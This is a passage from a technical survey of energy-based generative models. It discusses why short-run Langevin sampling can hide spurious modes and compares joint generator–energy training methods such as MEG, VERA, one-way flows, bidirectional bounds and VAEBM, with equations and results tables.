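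The energy difference $d$ determines whether training is stable. When $d$ is negative, the samples have higher energy than the data, and updates tend to make the energy function steeper. The next chains therefore descend further, which can make $d$ positive. Updates then tend to flatten the function, and $d$ falls again. In a stable run, $d$ oscillates around zero.

This happens whether or not the chains converge. A loss near zero therefore shows that the training samples and the data have similar energies, but it doesn't show that $p_\theta$ resembles the data.

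A model trained with short chains from noise can learn to deliver them to realistic images just as they run out of steps. Suppose a typical noise image is a distance $R$ from a typical photograph. If the gradient moves the chain an average distance $r$ per step, training over $L$ steps adjusts the slope until

$$rL \approx R.$$

The chains follow almost straight paths to the data. If they run for more steps than usual, they move past the data towards lower energies. Training with longer chains doesn't necessarily solve this, because the slope of the energy can become proportionally gentler.

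Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, provide measurements that fit this explanation. They trained models on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of steps from noise:

| Steps | Average gradient | Steps × gradient | FID |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 7.78 | 39 | 213 |
| 25 | 1.76 | 44 | 92 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 49 | 68 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 49 | 64 |

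The number of steps increased twentyfold, but the number of steps multiplied by the gradient rose by only about a quarter. FID also improved, though this may be partly because the runs with longer chains had less random noise added to their training images.

When the noise is too small, chains that start from data or persist between updates behave like gradient descent and easily reach energies below those of the data. Training then flattens the energy function, which can give every image the same energy. Earlier methods avoided this with additions such as occasional restarts from noise.

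### The flower photographs and the noise setting

Nijkamp and colleagues compared two ways of training an energy function on Oxford Flowers 102, a collection of flower photographs. Both methods could produce realistic flowers with the chains used in training. The researchers then started Metropolis-corrected chains from real photographs and ran them for much longer than the training chains.

With the model trained on 100-step chains from noise, the photographs turned into oversaturated images, with extreme colours and much lower energy than the data. With the model trained on 500-step persistent chains, the long-run samples still looked like flowers. The training settings differed in several ways:

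| Training setting | Oversaturated long-run samples | Realistic long-run samples |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | Uniform noise | 10,000 stored images, initially noise |
| Steps per update | 100 | 500 |
| Step size $\epsilon$ | 1 | 0.015 |
| Langevin noise | None | Matched to the step size |
| Optimiser | Adam | Stochastic gradient descent |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

The step size was chosen to match the data's standard deviation in the direction where the data vary least. For 32-by-32 images with pixel values from $-1$ to 1, a step size of about 0.015 worked. Because the step size also sets the amount of noise, the energy function has to be steep enough to keep the chains near the data. If it becomes too steep, the samples vary less than the data, and training can correct the slope. With much less noise, the slope can instead adjust to the distance the chains need to travel.

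Persistent chains make training with correctly sized noise practical. Such training also worked when the chains restarted from noise for each update, but it then needed about 20,000 steps per update. Noise of 0.015 per step would on its own move a pixel by about 0.15 in 100 steps and by about 2.1 in 20,000 steps, which is roughly the full range of pixel values.

Training with Adam, which adapts the learning rate for each parameter, seemed to keep long-run samples from looking realistic, as did a learning rate too high for the number of sampling steps. Regularisation and normalisation were unnecessary.

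The flower comparison changes all these settings at once, so it does not isolate the effect of noise, but separate experiments support the explanation. With low noise, the slope adjusted to the number of steps. With enough noise, it settled at a level that balanced the noise. On two-dimensional data, where the whole density is visible, the low-noise model produced good short-run samples even though its density was far too concentrated. The model trained with more noise and 500-step persistent chains learned a density close to the true one.

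In Kim and Ye's analysis, too little noise made the density too broad, but that result applies to chains with enough time to settle. If a chain has too few steps to settle, training can make the energy so steep that the density is too concentrated.

The realistic flowers do not prove that the model has no spurious modes. The chains started from photographs and did not mix between modes, so the test covered the energy function only around those photographs. It could not show whether each kind of flower had the right weight, or whether a separate spurious mode existed elsewhere. Nijkamp and colleagues also judged the samples by eye. Still, the test clearly distinguishes the two models, which the models' short-run samples would not have done.

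### A claim of no spurious modes

Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, wrote that their models had no spurious modes. This is the method labelled IGEBM in the earlier comparison with VAEBM. Their evidence came from out-of-distribution detection with models trained on CIFAR-10:

| Foreign images | PixelCNN++ | Glow | Energy-based model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
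| House numbers | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Textures | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Images of a single colour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blends of two CIFAR-10 images | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance. The energy-based model did better on average than PixelCNN++ and Glow, two other models that assign probabilities to images. But every model detected random noise perfectly, and without that test the energy-based model's average is only 0.53. It also gave a single-colour image lower energy than a real photograph 70% of the time. These results support the claim that the model was better than the alternatives, but they don't show that it had no spurious modes.

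Long chains can find low-energy images that nobody thought to include in an out-of-distribution detection test, which compares energies only at images the researcher has chosen. The test's AUROC also depends only on how the energies rank the images, so it stays the same if every energy is divided by the same temperature. Yet the choice of temperature can determine whether the probability is spread over nearly all possible images or concentrated on a few.

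Nijkamp and colleagues ran long chains on one of Du and Mordatch's models, trained on ImageNet photographs, and obtained unrealistic, oversaturated images. The out-of-distribution test used a different model, trained by the same method on CIFAR-10. The two results are compatible because an energy function can give photographs lower energies than most images of house numbers and still give its lowest energies to images unlike either.

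Du and Mordatch had noticed the saturation and attributed it to long chains finding points of unusually high density. They showed that Glow also produced saturated images when sampled at a low temperature. This is a reasonable objection, because a narrow peak can have a high density but hold little of the total probability. Their sampler also added very little noise. On CIFAR-10 it used a gradient step of 10 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the gradient step was several hundred thousand times too large for the noise.

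A Markov chain with matched noise and a Metropolis correction can show how much probability a region holds, because it accounts for the region's volume as well as its density. Nijkamp and colleagues report using this correction for the flower photographs but not for the ImageNet model. Their ImageNet samples are therefore good evidence that the model has unrealistic low-energy regions, but weaker evidence of how much probability those regions hold.

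Du and Mordatch also compared the energies of generated and real images and found that the two histograms nearly matched. They took this as evidence that the samples came from the model's distribution. But training directly pushes the average energies together, and it can do so even when the Markov chains have not converged.

Likelihood estimates were too imprecise to detect spurious modes. For handwritten digits, the lower and upper bounds on the log-likelihood were 1,925 and 2,218, a gap of 293. A spurious mode with half of the probability would change the log-likelihood by only 0.69.

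### Keeping the sampler and discarding the energy

If the short-run samples are good, one can treat the short chain itself as the model. In a 2019 paper, Nijkamp and colleagues start every chain from uniform noise, run it for a fixed number of steps and regard the result as the output of a generator. After training, they keep this sampler and stop treating the energy function as a density. They call the usual interpretation "a wrong sampler of a wrong model", but argue that the sampler is valid in its own right.

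Their argument is based on matching averages. Suppose the energy is a weighted sum of fixed image features, $E_\theta(x) = -\theta\cdot h(x)$. If $q$ is the distribution of short-run samples, training stops when

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[h(x)].$$

The sampler then reproduces the average features of the data, even if $p_\theta$ does not. The maximum-likelihood model, $p_{\text{ML}}$, has the same average features, and the difference between the two is

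$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{ML}}) = H(p_{\text{ML}}) - H(q),$$

where $H$ is entropy. A sampler with too little variety is therefore further from the maximum-likelihood model. This is a reason to start from uniform noise, which has the highest possible entropy.

With a deep network, the features change during training, so the guarantee is less specific. Matching averages also doesn't ensure that every mode is present, because losing a mode with 1% of the data may barely change the averages. A limited GAN discriminator has the same problem.

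The samples were competitive with early GANs. On celebrity faces, the 100-step sampler had an FID of 23.0, compared with 32.7 for DCGAN. Searching for a suitable starting point also allowed the sampler to reconstruct held-out images. This works because the chains do not mix. If a chain had mixed, its final image would not depend on its starting point.

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2021), in *EBMs Trained with Maximum Likelihood are Generator Models*, made the comparison with generators more exact by removing the noise altogether. The chain then follows

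$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\nabla_x E_\theta(x).$$

Each starting point leads to one output, and under mild conditions the process is reversible. This allows the density of the outputs to be computed exactly:

$$\log q(x_T) = \log p_0(x_0) + \int_0^T \mathrm{Tr}\!\left[\nabla_x^2 E_\theta(x_t)\right]dt.$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting distribution, and the integral accounts for how much the paths spread out or come together. On a spiral and a grid of nine Gaussians, this density matched the data well, while $\exp(-E_\theta)$ did not. Training with noise gave the same mismatch between the energy function and the data.

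On images, removing the noise improved the FID. Adding a GAN-style loss, which trains the sampler to produce images with lower energy, improved it further:

| Sampler | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| With reduced noise | 15.4 | 61.7 | 70.4 | 69.6 |
| Without noise | 11.7 | 50.1 | 61.6 | 56.6 |
| Without noise, with generator loss | 7.7 | 40.6 | 47.9 | 34.8 |

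The experiment shows that short-run sampling can produce good images without noise. Its noisy sampler used less noise than Langevin dynamics requires, because training otherwise diverged quickly, so the experiment does not show that noise would harm a sampler that converges. To learn a valid density, Xiao and colleagues suggest focusing on training methods that avoid sampling.

Discarding the energy is acceptable when the only goal is to generate samples. The starting distribution, number of steps, step size and noise then become part of the model, so changing any of them changes the generator. Recall and mode counts are still needed to evaluate it, as they are for a GAN. A noise-free chain is a continuous function of its starting point, so, like a GAN, it has difficulty separating modes without producing samples between them.

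Spurious modes are not acceptable when a result depends on the energy being a correct log-probability, as when a scientist uses an RBM to estimate the distribution behind a dataset. Anomaly detection is less strict because it needs only a useful ranking, which one can test on the anomalies of interest. Anyone who plans to run chains longer than those used in training should test chains of that length.

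### The 2026 transformer energy model

TEM, an October 2026 model by Lee and colleagues, shows how well a biased short-run sampler can work. Its largest version, with 609 million parameters, has an FID of 8.24 on ImageNet photographs at 512 by 512 pixels, compared with 12.03 for the diffusion model DiT-XL without classifier-free guidance. Guidance strengthens the effect of the class label, which usually makes images more recognisable but less varied. With it, DiT-XL reaches 3.04.

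For 256-by-256 images, Lee and colleagues measured precision and recall with different numbers of sampling steps, after training with 40:

| Model and setting | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TEM-XL, 40 steps | 7.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| TEM-XL, 60 steps | 3.82 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| TEM-XL, 80 steps | 4.72 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| DiT-XL, no guidance | 9.62 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DiT-XL, moderate guidance | 3.22 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
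| DiT-XL, stronger guidance | 2.27 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

Running TEM for 60 steps removes noise that remains after 40 and greatly improves the FID, but recall keeps falling as the chains get longer. At the same precision of 0.76, TEM-XL has a recall of 0.57 and DiT-XL has 0.62, so TEM covers somewhat less of the data. TEM used less than a quarter of DiT-XL's training compute.

The step counts understate how long many of the chains have run. The first 5,000 evaluation chains start from noise, but later ones continue from stored 40-step samples, so the 60 steps include only those added for each image. The stored samples come from the finished model, which avoids the problem of reusing training chains.

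Lee and colleagues also use the energy function to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Its average AUROC is 0.72, compared with 0.60 for DiT-XL's denoising error. TEM does much better on wildlife photographs (0.90 against 0.78) but slightly worse on one dataset of places (0.64 against 0.67). Adding energies also lets TEM combine separate requirements, such as placing objects at particular positions. It succeeds in 77% of scenes with two objects but only 27% of scenes with three, about the same as a diffusion method's 26% with three.

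These results are useful but do not establish that the energy function is a correct density. Lee and colleagues extended the sampling to 120 steps and did not report a long Metropolis-corrected run. The falling recall suggests that the chains are moving towards a distribution more concentrated than the data, though 80 or 120 steps are too few to show which distribution they would converge to.

A long-run test of TEM would first have to choose the temperature. TEM's sampler uses a gradient step of 500 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives $T = 0.0000025$. The unscaled density $\exp(-E)$ is probably almost flat. For example, if 40 equal gradient steps move each of an image's 4,096 compressed values by 1 in a straight line, the energy falls by only about 0.2, so the end of the path is only 1.2 times as probable as the start. A chain run on $\exp(-E)$ would probably produce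 mostly noise, so the test should use $\exp(-E/T)$, the density that the sampler approximately follows.

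## Training a generator and an energy function together

A generator can produce a sample in one pass, and an energy function can compare the probabilities of any two inputs. If the two networks train together, the generator can supply negative samples without a slow Markov chain, and the energy function can guide where the generator places probability. But an error in one network can then cause an error in the other.

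### Replacing the Markov chain with a generator

Kim and Bengio (2016), in *Deep Directed Generative Models with Energy-Based Probability Estimation*, repeat three steps:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch of generated samples $G(z)$.
2. Lower the energy of the training examples and raise the energy of the generated samples.
3. Adjust the generator to bring its distribution, $p_g$, closer to the energy model's distribution, $p_\theta$.

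Step 2 is the usual maximum-likelihood update with samples from $p_g$ in place of samples from $p_\theta$, so it is accurate only if the two distributions are close. Step 3 brings them together by minimising the reverse KL from the generator to the energy model:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_\theta) &= \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[\log p_g(x) - \log p_\theta(x)] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[\log p_g(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[E_\theta(x)] + \log Z_\theta \\
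&= -H(p_g) + \mathbb{E}_{z}[E_\theta(G(z))] + \log Z_\theta.
\end{aligned}$$

The partition function does not depend on the generator, which leaves the loss

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_{z}[E_\theta(G(z))] - H(p_g).$$

The first term moves samples towards low energy. On its own, it would be lowest if every sample sat at the point with the least energy. The entropy $H(p_g)$ counteracts this by favoring generators whose samples are spread out. Suppose the energy function has two equally wide wells, one of them 1 unit deeper. Without the entropy term, the best generator puts every sample in the deeper well, but with it, the best generator puts 73% there and 27% in the other, which are the probabilities that the energy function gives to the two wells.

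The entropy term also makes the energy function useful after training. In an ideal GAN, the discriminator ends up outputting ½ everywhere, so it retains no information about which images are more probable. With the entropy term, the generator reaches equilibrium only when $p_g$ is proportional to $\exp(-E_\theta)$. If $p_g$ also matches the data, the energy must equal $-\log p_{\text{data}}$ plus a constant.

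Entropy is difficult to compute because a generator provides samples without their densities. Kim and Bengio used a rough substitute based on batch normalisation, a layer that gives each activation a learned mean and standard deviation. They treated each activation as a separate Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_a$ and summed the entropies, $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\,\sigma_a^2)$. Maximising this sum encourages varied activations, but later layers can still turn very different activations into the same image.

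The evidence consists of plots for two 2D datasets and sample images of digits, faces and bedrooms. In the plots, the samples and the energy function match the data well, but there is no count of modes for the images.

### How a dropped mode becomes a spurious mode

Consider again an energy function with two equal wells, only one of which contains data. A parameter $b$ raises the energy of the empty well. Exact training raises $b$ in proportion to the well's share of the model's probability, but with a generator the update is

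$$\Delta b = \eta\,q,$$

where $q$ is the share of generated samples in the empty well. If the generator never produces a sample there, $b$ never changes, and the spurious well keeps half of the model's probability however long training lasts. The generated samples meanwhile look perfect.

If the generator matches the energy function within the first well but puts no samples in the empty one, its reverse KL to the energy model is $\log 2$, or 0.69. It could lower this loss by putting samples in the empty well, but its gradient is zero, as it is for a GAN stuck on half of the data.

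If the generator instead misses a real mode, the energy function gives that mode too much probability. Suppose the data have ten equal modes, one for each digit, and the generator drops the 4s. The positive phase keeps lowering the energy of the 4s, and no generated 4s raise it again. If each mode's energy has its own parameter and the learning rate is 0.1, the energy of the 4s falls by 0.01 per step. After 1,000 steps it has fallen by 10, and the 4s hold more than 99.9% of the model's probability instead of 10%. The energy keeps falling unless it eventually leads the generator to produce 4s, which may happen and would correct the error.

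Rearranging the formula for the reverse KL shows what goes wrong in both cases:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[\log p_\theta(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[E_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_g}[E_\theta(x)] + H(p_g) + \mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

Maximum likelihood minimises the left-hand side. The energy update leaves out the KL term on the right, so it minimises only a lower bound on that quantity. It can reduce this bound without improving the model, by making the energy function's distribution differ more from the generator's.

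In *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the energy of the training data drifted towards minus infinity on a small dataset. In another experiment, they fixed the energy at its correct value, $-\log p_{\text{data}}$, and trained only the generator. The generator still collapsed, so a correct energy function does not guarantee a good generator.

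### Maximum Entropy Generators

Kumar and colleagues developed Maximum Entropy Generators (MEG), which use a third network to estimate the entropy. The losses for the energy function and the generator are

$$\begin{aligned}
L_E &= \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[E_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[E_\theta(G(z))] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\lVert\nabla_x E_\theta(x)\rVert^2\right], \\
L_G &= \mathbb{E}_z[E_\theta(G(z))] - \hat I(G(z), z),
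\end{aligned}$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$. Training updates the energy function five times for each generator update.

The term $\hat I$ estimates the mutual information between the generator's input and its output, which measures how much the image reveals about the input. It relates to entropy through

$$I(x,z) = H(x) - H(x\mid z).$$

A generator's input determines its output, so Kumar and colleagues set $H(x\mid z)$ to zero and treat mutual information as equal to entropy. Geng and colleagues point out that for continuous images $H(x\mid z)$ is minus infinity. Adding a little Gaussian noise to each generated image fixes this by making $H(x\mid z)$ a finite constant, so that raising the mutual information raises the entropy.

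To estimate mutual information, the third network gives a score $c(x,z)$ to pairs of images and inputs. Some pairs are genuine, and others combine an image with a shuffled input, $z'$. The estimate is

$$\hat I = \max_c\; \mathbb{E}[\log\sigma(c(G(z),z))] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1-\sigma(c(G(z),z')))].$$

This is the GAN discriminator's objective applied to pairs. If every input gives the same image, the network can do no better than chance, and $\hat I$ is $-\log 4$, about $-1.39$. If it can identify every genuine pair, $\hat I$ approaches its maximum of zero.

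Because of this maximum, the estimate protects against mode collapse more directly than against mode dropping. A generator that draws only 7s, but a recognisably different 7 for each input, could score close to zero. If it spread its samples over ten equally varied digits, its true entropy would rise by $\log 10$, or 2.3, but $\hat I$ could barely increase. The generator would have to recover the other nine digits mainly through the fall in their energies.

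The gradient penalty keeps the energies from diverging, a problem Kumar and colleagues had found. It comes from the score-matching objective but leaves out the second-derivative term, which takes too much computation for deep networks. The remaining term pushes the energy function to be too flat. For data from a standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions, the correct energy has an average squared slope of $D$ at the data points, but the penalty is lowest when the slope is zero. The penalty therefore makes training more stable but the density somewhat less accurate.

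On StackedMNIST, MEG found every mode in nearly the right proportions:

| Test | Method | Modes found | KL | Effective modes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three digits | WGAN-GP | 959 of 1,000 | 0.73 | 482 |
| Three digits | MEG | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.031 | 969 |
| Four digits | WGAN-GP | 9,538 of 10,000 | 0.914 | 4,008 |
| Four digits | MEG | 10,000 of 10,000 | 0.048 | 9,531 |

These results do not establish that the entropy term caused the difference, because WGAN-GP also uses a different gradient penalty, which pushes the slope toward 1 instead of 0. When Geng and colleagues gave a GAN of the same family a penalty that pushes the slope toward 0, it covered all 1,000 modes without an entropy term. Its KL was 0.048, compared with 0.042 for MEG in the same experiment. R3GAN, which also has no entropy term, later reached a KL of 0.029.

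Geng and colleagues' KL divergences may not be comparable with those in other papers. They report 8.01 for DCGAN, but the usual formula gives at most $\log 1000$, or 6.91. The comparison between their own models still suggests that the penalty accounts for much of MEG's advantage over WGAN-GP.

### Running chains through the generator's input

After training, Kumar and colleagues improve MEG's samples with a Markov chain that moves through the generator's input space. Each step proposes

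$$z' = z - \alpha\,\nabla_z E_\theta(G(z)) + \sqrt{2\alpha}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I),$$

and a Metropolis–Hastings test accepts or rejects the move. Small changes in $z$ usually keep the image realistic, which helps these chains mix better than chains in pixel space.

The chain gives each $z$ a probability proportional to $\exp(-E_\theta(G(z)))$, so the resulting images do not follow $p_\theta$. If the generator already matched the energy function, drawing $z$ from its original Gaussian would give samples from $p_\theta$, and the chain's weighting would favour low-energy images a second time. Kumar and colleagues intend this bias towards high-density images, and compare it to methods that restrict a GAN's inputs to improve quality.

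On CIFAR-10, the chains improved the Inception Score much more than the FID:

| Method | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| WGAN-GP | 6.81 | 31.0 |
| MEG, generator alone | 6.49 | 35.0 |
| MEG with chains | 7.31 | 33.2 |

Even with the chains, MEG had a worse FID than WGAN-GP. Images can become more recognisable without the whole distribution getting much closer to the data.

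The evidence that MEG avoids spurious modes is weaker than the evidence that it covers real ones. It consists of density plots for three two-dimensional datasets: a grid of 25 Gaussians, a ring of eight and a spiral. The densities are sharp, with no visible spurious modes. In two dimensions, however, a generator can easily produce samples throughout the region around the data, which is impossible in the space of images.

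In image experiments, pixel-space chains drifted into spurious modes, which is evidence that joint training does not always remove them. Chains run in the generator's input space cannot find a spurious mode that the generator missed during training, because they only visit images the generator can produce.

### Other estimates of the entropy

Grathwohl and colleagues' method, VERA, estimates the gradient of the entropy directly. It adds noise to the generator's output, so that several inputs could have produced the same sample. It then approximates the distribution of those inputs and uses it to calculate how the generator's density changes around the sample. In principle, VERA's estimate penalises dropped modes more directly than MEG's does.

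VERA learned a sharp density on Geng and colleagues' two-dimensional data but did worse than MEG on images. It found 989 StackedMNIST modes with a KL of 0.152, and its FID on CIFAR-10 was 66, compared with 35 for MEG. Geng and colleagues could not reproduce VERA's originally reported results, even after an extensive search for good settings. The method may therefore be capable of better results than theirs, but it also appears difficult to tune.

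The chosen settings multiply the entropy by a weight $w$ of only 0.0001. The ideal generator then has a density proportional to $\exp(-E_\theta/w)$ instead of $\exp(-E_\theta)$, so an energy difference of 0.001 changes the density by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Anyone who uses the energy as a log-probability, or tests it with long Markov chains, has to divide it by $w$ first.

Ben-Dov, Gupta and colleagues, in *Adversarial Likelihood Estimation With One-Way Flows*, designed a generator whose density they can calculate. Normalizing flows already do this, but they must run backwards as well as forwards, which restricts their architecture. A one-way flow only needs the density of its own samples, so it never has to run backwards. It adds random numbers to a short input until it has as many numbers as the image, then passes them through layers that are never narrower than the image.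 If $u$ is the extended input and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to $u$, then

$$\log p_g(x) = \log p(u) - \log|\det J|.$$

Knowing the density also improves the negative phase. Ben-Dov and colleagues estimate the partition function as

$$Z_\theta \approx \frac1S\sum_{i=1}^{S}\frac{\exp(-E_\theta(x_i))}{p_g(x_i)}, \qquad x_i\sim p_g,$$

which gives more weight to samples that the generator produces too rarely. Suppose a spurious well holds half of the model's probability but receives only 1% of the generated samples. Each sample from that well then counts 99 times as much as a sample from the other well, and the negative phase recovers the right proportions on average. But a batch of 64 has about a 53% chance of containing no sample from the spurious well, and the weights can do nothing about a well that the generator never visits.

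With one sample per estimate, the energy update reduces to that of a Wasserstein GAN, the family that includes WGAN-GP. The method therefore needs several samples per estimate to correct for differences between the generator and the energy function.

Computing the determinant takes a lot of computation for images, so Ben-Dov and colleagues approximate its logarithm by $n\log\lVert Jv\rVert$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $v$ is a random direction. On average this overestimates the entropy when the generator stretches some directions more than others. If a two-dimensional generator stretches one direction by 10 and shrinks the other to 0.1, the true value is 0 but the average estimate is 3.2. If the second direction shrinks to nothing, the true value falls to minus infinity but the average estimate is still 3.2. The approximation can therefore fail to detect that a generator has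 lost a whole dimension of variety.

The main mode-counting experiment avoided this problem by calculating the determinants exactly. It measured how many Gaussians each generator found and how many samples fell within three standard deviations of one:

| Method | Ring: modes of 8 | Ring: samples near a mode | Grid: modes of 25 | Grid: samples near a mode |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard GAN | 1 | 99.3% | 3.3 | 0.5% |
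| VEEGAN | 8 | 52.9% | 24.6 | 40% |
| One-way flow | 8 | 71.2% | 25 | 52.5% |

About 99% of samples from the true distribution would fall that close to a mode. The one-way flow solved the mode dropping but placed nearly half of its grid samples too far from any mode. Its results also do not show how well the approximate determinant protects modes in images.

### Bounding the likelihood from both sides

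Geng and colleagues address the runaway energies by using different bounds for the two networks. The generator still maximises a lower bound on the negative log-likelihood, but the energy function minimises an upper bound, so it can no longer improve its loss simply by moving away from the generator.

The idea comes from their 2021 conference paper, which the 2025 version extends with more bounds. One version of the lower bound uses the smallest amount, $s_1$, by which the generator stretches its input in any direction. For a $d$-dimensional input,

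$$H(p_g) \ge H(p_z) + d\,\mathbb{E}_z[\log s_1(z)].$$

Raising this bound stops the generator from flattening any direction of its input, unlike the approximation for one-way flows. But finding $s_1$ requires an inner loop, which Geng and colleagues stop early to save time, so the result can be slightly too high to be a true lower bound. Their other lower bound uses MEG's mutual-information estimate.

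To obtain an upper bound, they add a penalty for differences between the slopes of the two log-densities:

$$M\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\!\left[\lVert\nabla_x E_\theta(x)+\nabla_x\log p_g(x)\rVert^p\right] + \text{constant}.$$

$M$ and $p$ are constants. The penalty is zero when the generator matches the energy function, and it justifies gradient penalties in terms of likelihood.

This penalty can still miss spurious modes. If the generator matches one of two equal wells and never visits the other, the slopes agree at every generated sample, so the penalty is zero even though the true KL is 0.69. The full theorem accounts for the difference through its constant, which depends on slopes everywhere, but training ignores that constant. Score matching has the same weakness.

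The alternative upper bound compares slopes after adding different amounts of noise, which can make the slopes sensitive to mode weights, as in diffusion models. In most experiments, however, the largest noise level was 0.1 for pixels between $-1$ and 1, which is probably too little to connect distant modes. Geng and colleagues also leave out the difference that remains between the two distributions at that noise level. Bidirectional bounds are therefore a reasonable way to stabilize energies, but they don't reliably remove unvisited spurious modes.

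The image results vary with the choice of bounds. The table gives the FID on CIFAR-10 and the AUROC for two out-of-distribution tests. In the first test, models trained on CIFAR-10 had to distinguish its images from pictures of house numbers. In the second, models trained on anime faces had to distinguish them from pictures of bedrooms.

| Method | FID | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, bedrooms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
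| Wasserstein GAN with zero-slope penalty | 29.3 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| MEG | 34.6 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| VERA | 66.4 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Stretch bound and slope penalty | 28.6 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Mutual information and noise bound | 30.4 | 0.53 | 0.84 |

Neither pair of bounds was good at both detection tests. The GAN, which is not trained to produce a density, detected house numbers about as well as MEG. A good AUROC on one dataset is therefore poor evidence that a method has learned the right energy function.

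On StackedMNIST, the stretch bound with the slope penalty found all 1,000 modes in a fully connected network but collapsed in a convolutional one. The mutual-information and noise bounds together found all 1,000 in a convolutional network and 988 in a fully connected one. Training with the stretch bound takes about 2.5 times as much compute as training the GAN, while training with the mutual-information and noise bounds takes about 1.3 times as much.

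In theory, the entropy should have a weight of 1, but this worked badly for the stretch bound with the slope penalty on CIFAR-10. Raising the weight from 0.0001 to 1 worsened the FID from 28.6 to 45.1. It also reduced a score that emphasises recall from 0.93 to 0.78, so more weight on entropy did not improve coverage.

### Starting with a VAE

VAEBM starts with a model that tends to cover too much and uses an energy function to remove the excess. Xiao and colleagues first train a VAE by maximising a lower bound on the likelihood, which strongly discourages missing modes. They then freeze it and train the energy function in the combined model

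$$p(x) = \frac{p_{\text{VAE}}(x)\exp(-E_\theta(x))}{Z}.$$

The negative samples come from short Langevin chains that start at VAE samples. Training the VAE first makes spurious modes easier to correct, because the VAE already generates many of the unrealistic images that the energy function needs to learn to reject. A generator with too little coverage would never produce those images.

The chains move through the VAE's random inputs, $\epsilon$, including the noise that it adds to pixels. Their target is proportional to

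$$p(\epsilon)\exp(-E_\theta(x(\epsilon))).$$

Unlike MEG's chains, these include the original probability of the inputs, so a chain that ran long enough would sample from the combined model.

A comparison of smaller models on CIFAR-10 shows that a good starting point explains only part of the improvement:

| Method | FID |
|---|---:|
| VAE alone | 56.0 |
| Energy function on pixels, chains from noise | 48.9 |
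| Energy function on pixels, chains from VAE samples | 29.3 |
| VAE decoder trained further as a GAN | 20.4 |
| VAEBM | 13.0 |

VAEBM's KL of 0.087 on StackedMNIST is equivalent to 917 equally common modes. Its out-of-distribution scores give only indirect evidence about spurious modes.

An experiment with 25 Gaussians in two dimensions is more informative because Xiao and colleagues could calculate the partition function by numerical integration. The average log-likelihood of test data was $-2.97$ under the VAE, $-1.50$ under VAEBM and $-1.10$ under the true distribution. The energy function thus reduced the forward KL divergence from 1.87 to 0.40. If misplaced probability caused all of the divergence in both models, 85% of the VAE's samples and a third of VAEBM's would be spurious.

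### Adding an energy function to a GAN

A GAN's discriminator already contains information that can correct its generator. For a perfect discriminator with raw score $a(x)$,

$$p_{\text{data}}(x) = p_g(x)\,e^{a(x)}.$$

Che, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model*, use this formula to improve samples from a finished GAN. Their method, discriminator-driven latent sampling, runs a Markov chain on the generator's input with the energy

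$$E(z) = -\log p_z(z) - a(G(z)).$$

Suppose 10% of the data are 4s but the generator produces them only 1% of the time. The factor $e^a$ is then 10, which restores the right proportion. For a symbol that never occurs in the data, the factor is zero. But if the generator never produces a 4, no factor can restore the 4s.

An experiment with 25 Gaussians confirms this limit. The chains raised the share of samples within four standard deviations of a mode from 70% to 98%, but the average number of modes recovered stayed at 24.8. On CIFAR-10, the chains lowered the FID of an existing GAN from 21.7 to 15.4 and raised its Inception Score from 8.22 to 9.09.

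Che and colleagues also suggest adding Gaussian noise to the generator's output and letting the chain adjust the noise. This can move a slightly wrong sample onto a nearby mode. In theory the noise gives every image some probability, but a small amount will not turn a 7 into a convincing 4.

Arbel, Zhou and Gretton (2021), in *Generalized Energy Based Models*, build the correction into training. Their model consists of both the generator and an energy function that reweights its samples:

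$$p(x) \propto p_g(x)\exp(-E_\theta(x)).$$

With the generator fixed, the energy function learns by maximising

$$-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[E_\theta(x)] - \log\mathbb{E}_{p_g}[\exp(-E_\theta(x))].$$

The gradient of the second term gives more weight to generated samples with low energy, so it provides the negative phase of the combined model without a Markov chain. The generator then trains to reduce the remaining difference from the data, and the two steps alternate.

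In this arrangement, a low-energy region that the generator never reaches is harmless because the combined model gives it no probability. But a mode that the generator drops is also missing from the combined model. Arbel and colleagues prove that the best energy function cannot increase the forward KL when the generator's own forward KL is finite. That condition fails if the generator gives no probability to part of the data, and they say that they do not address mode collapse.

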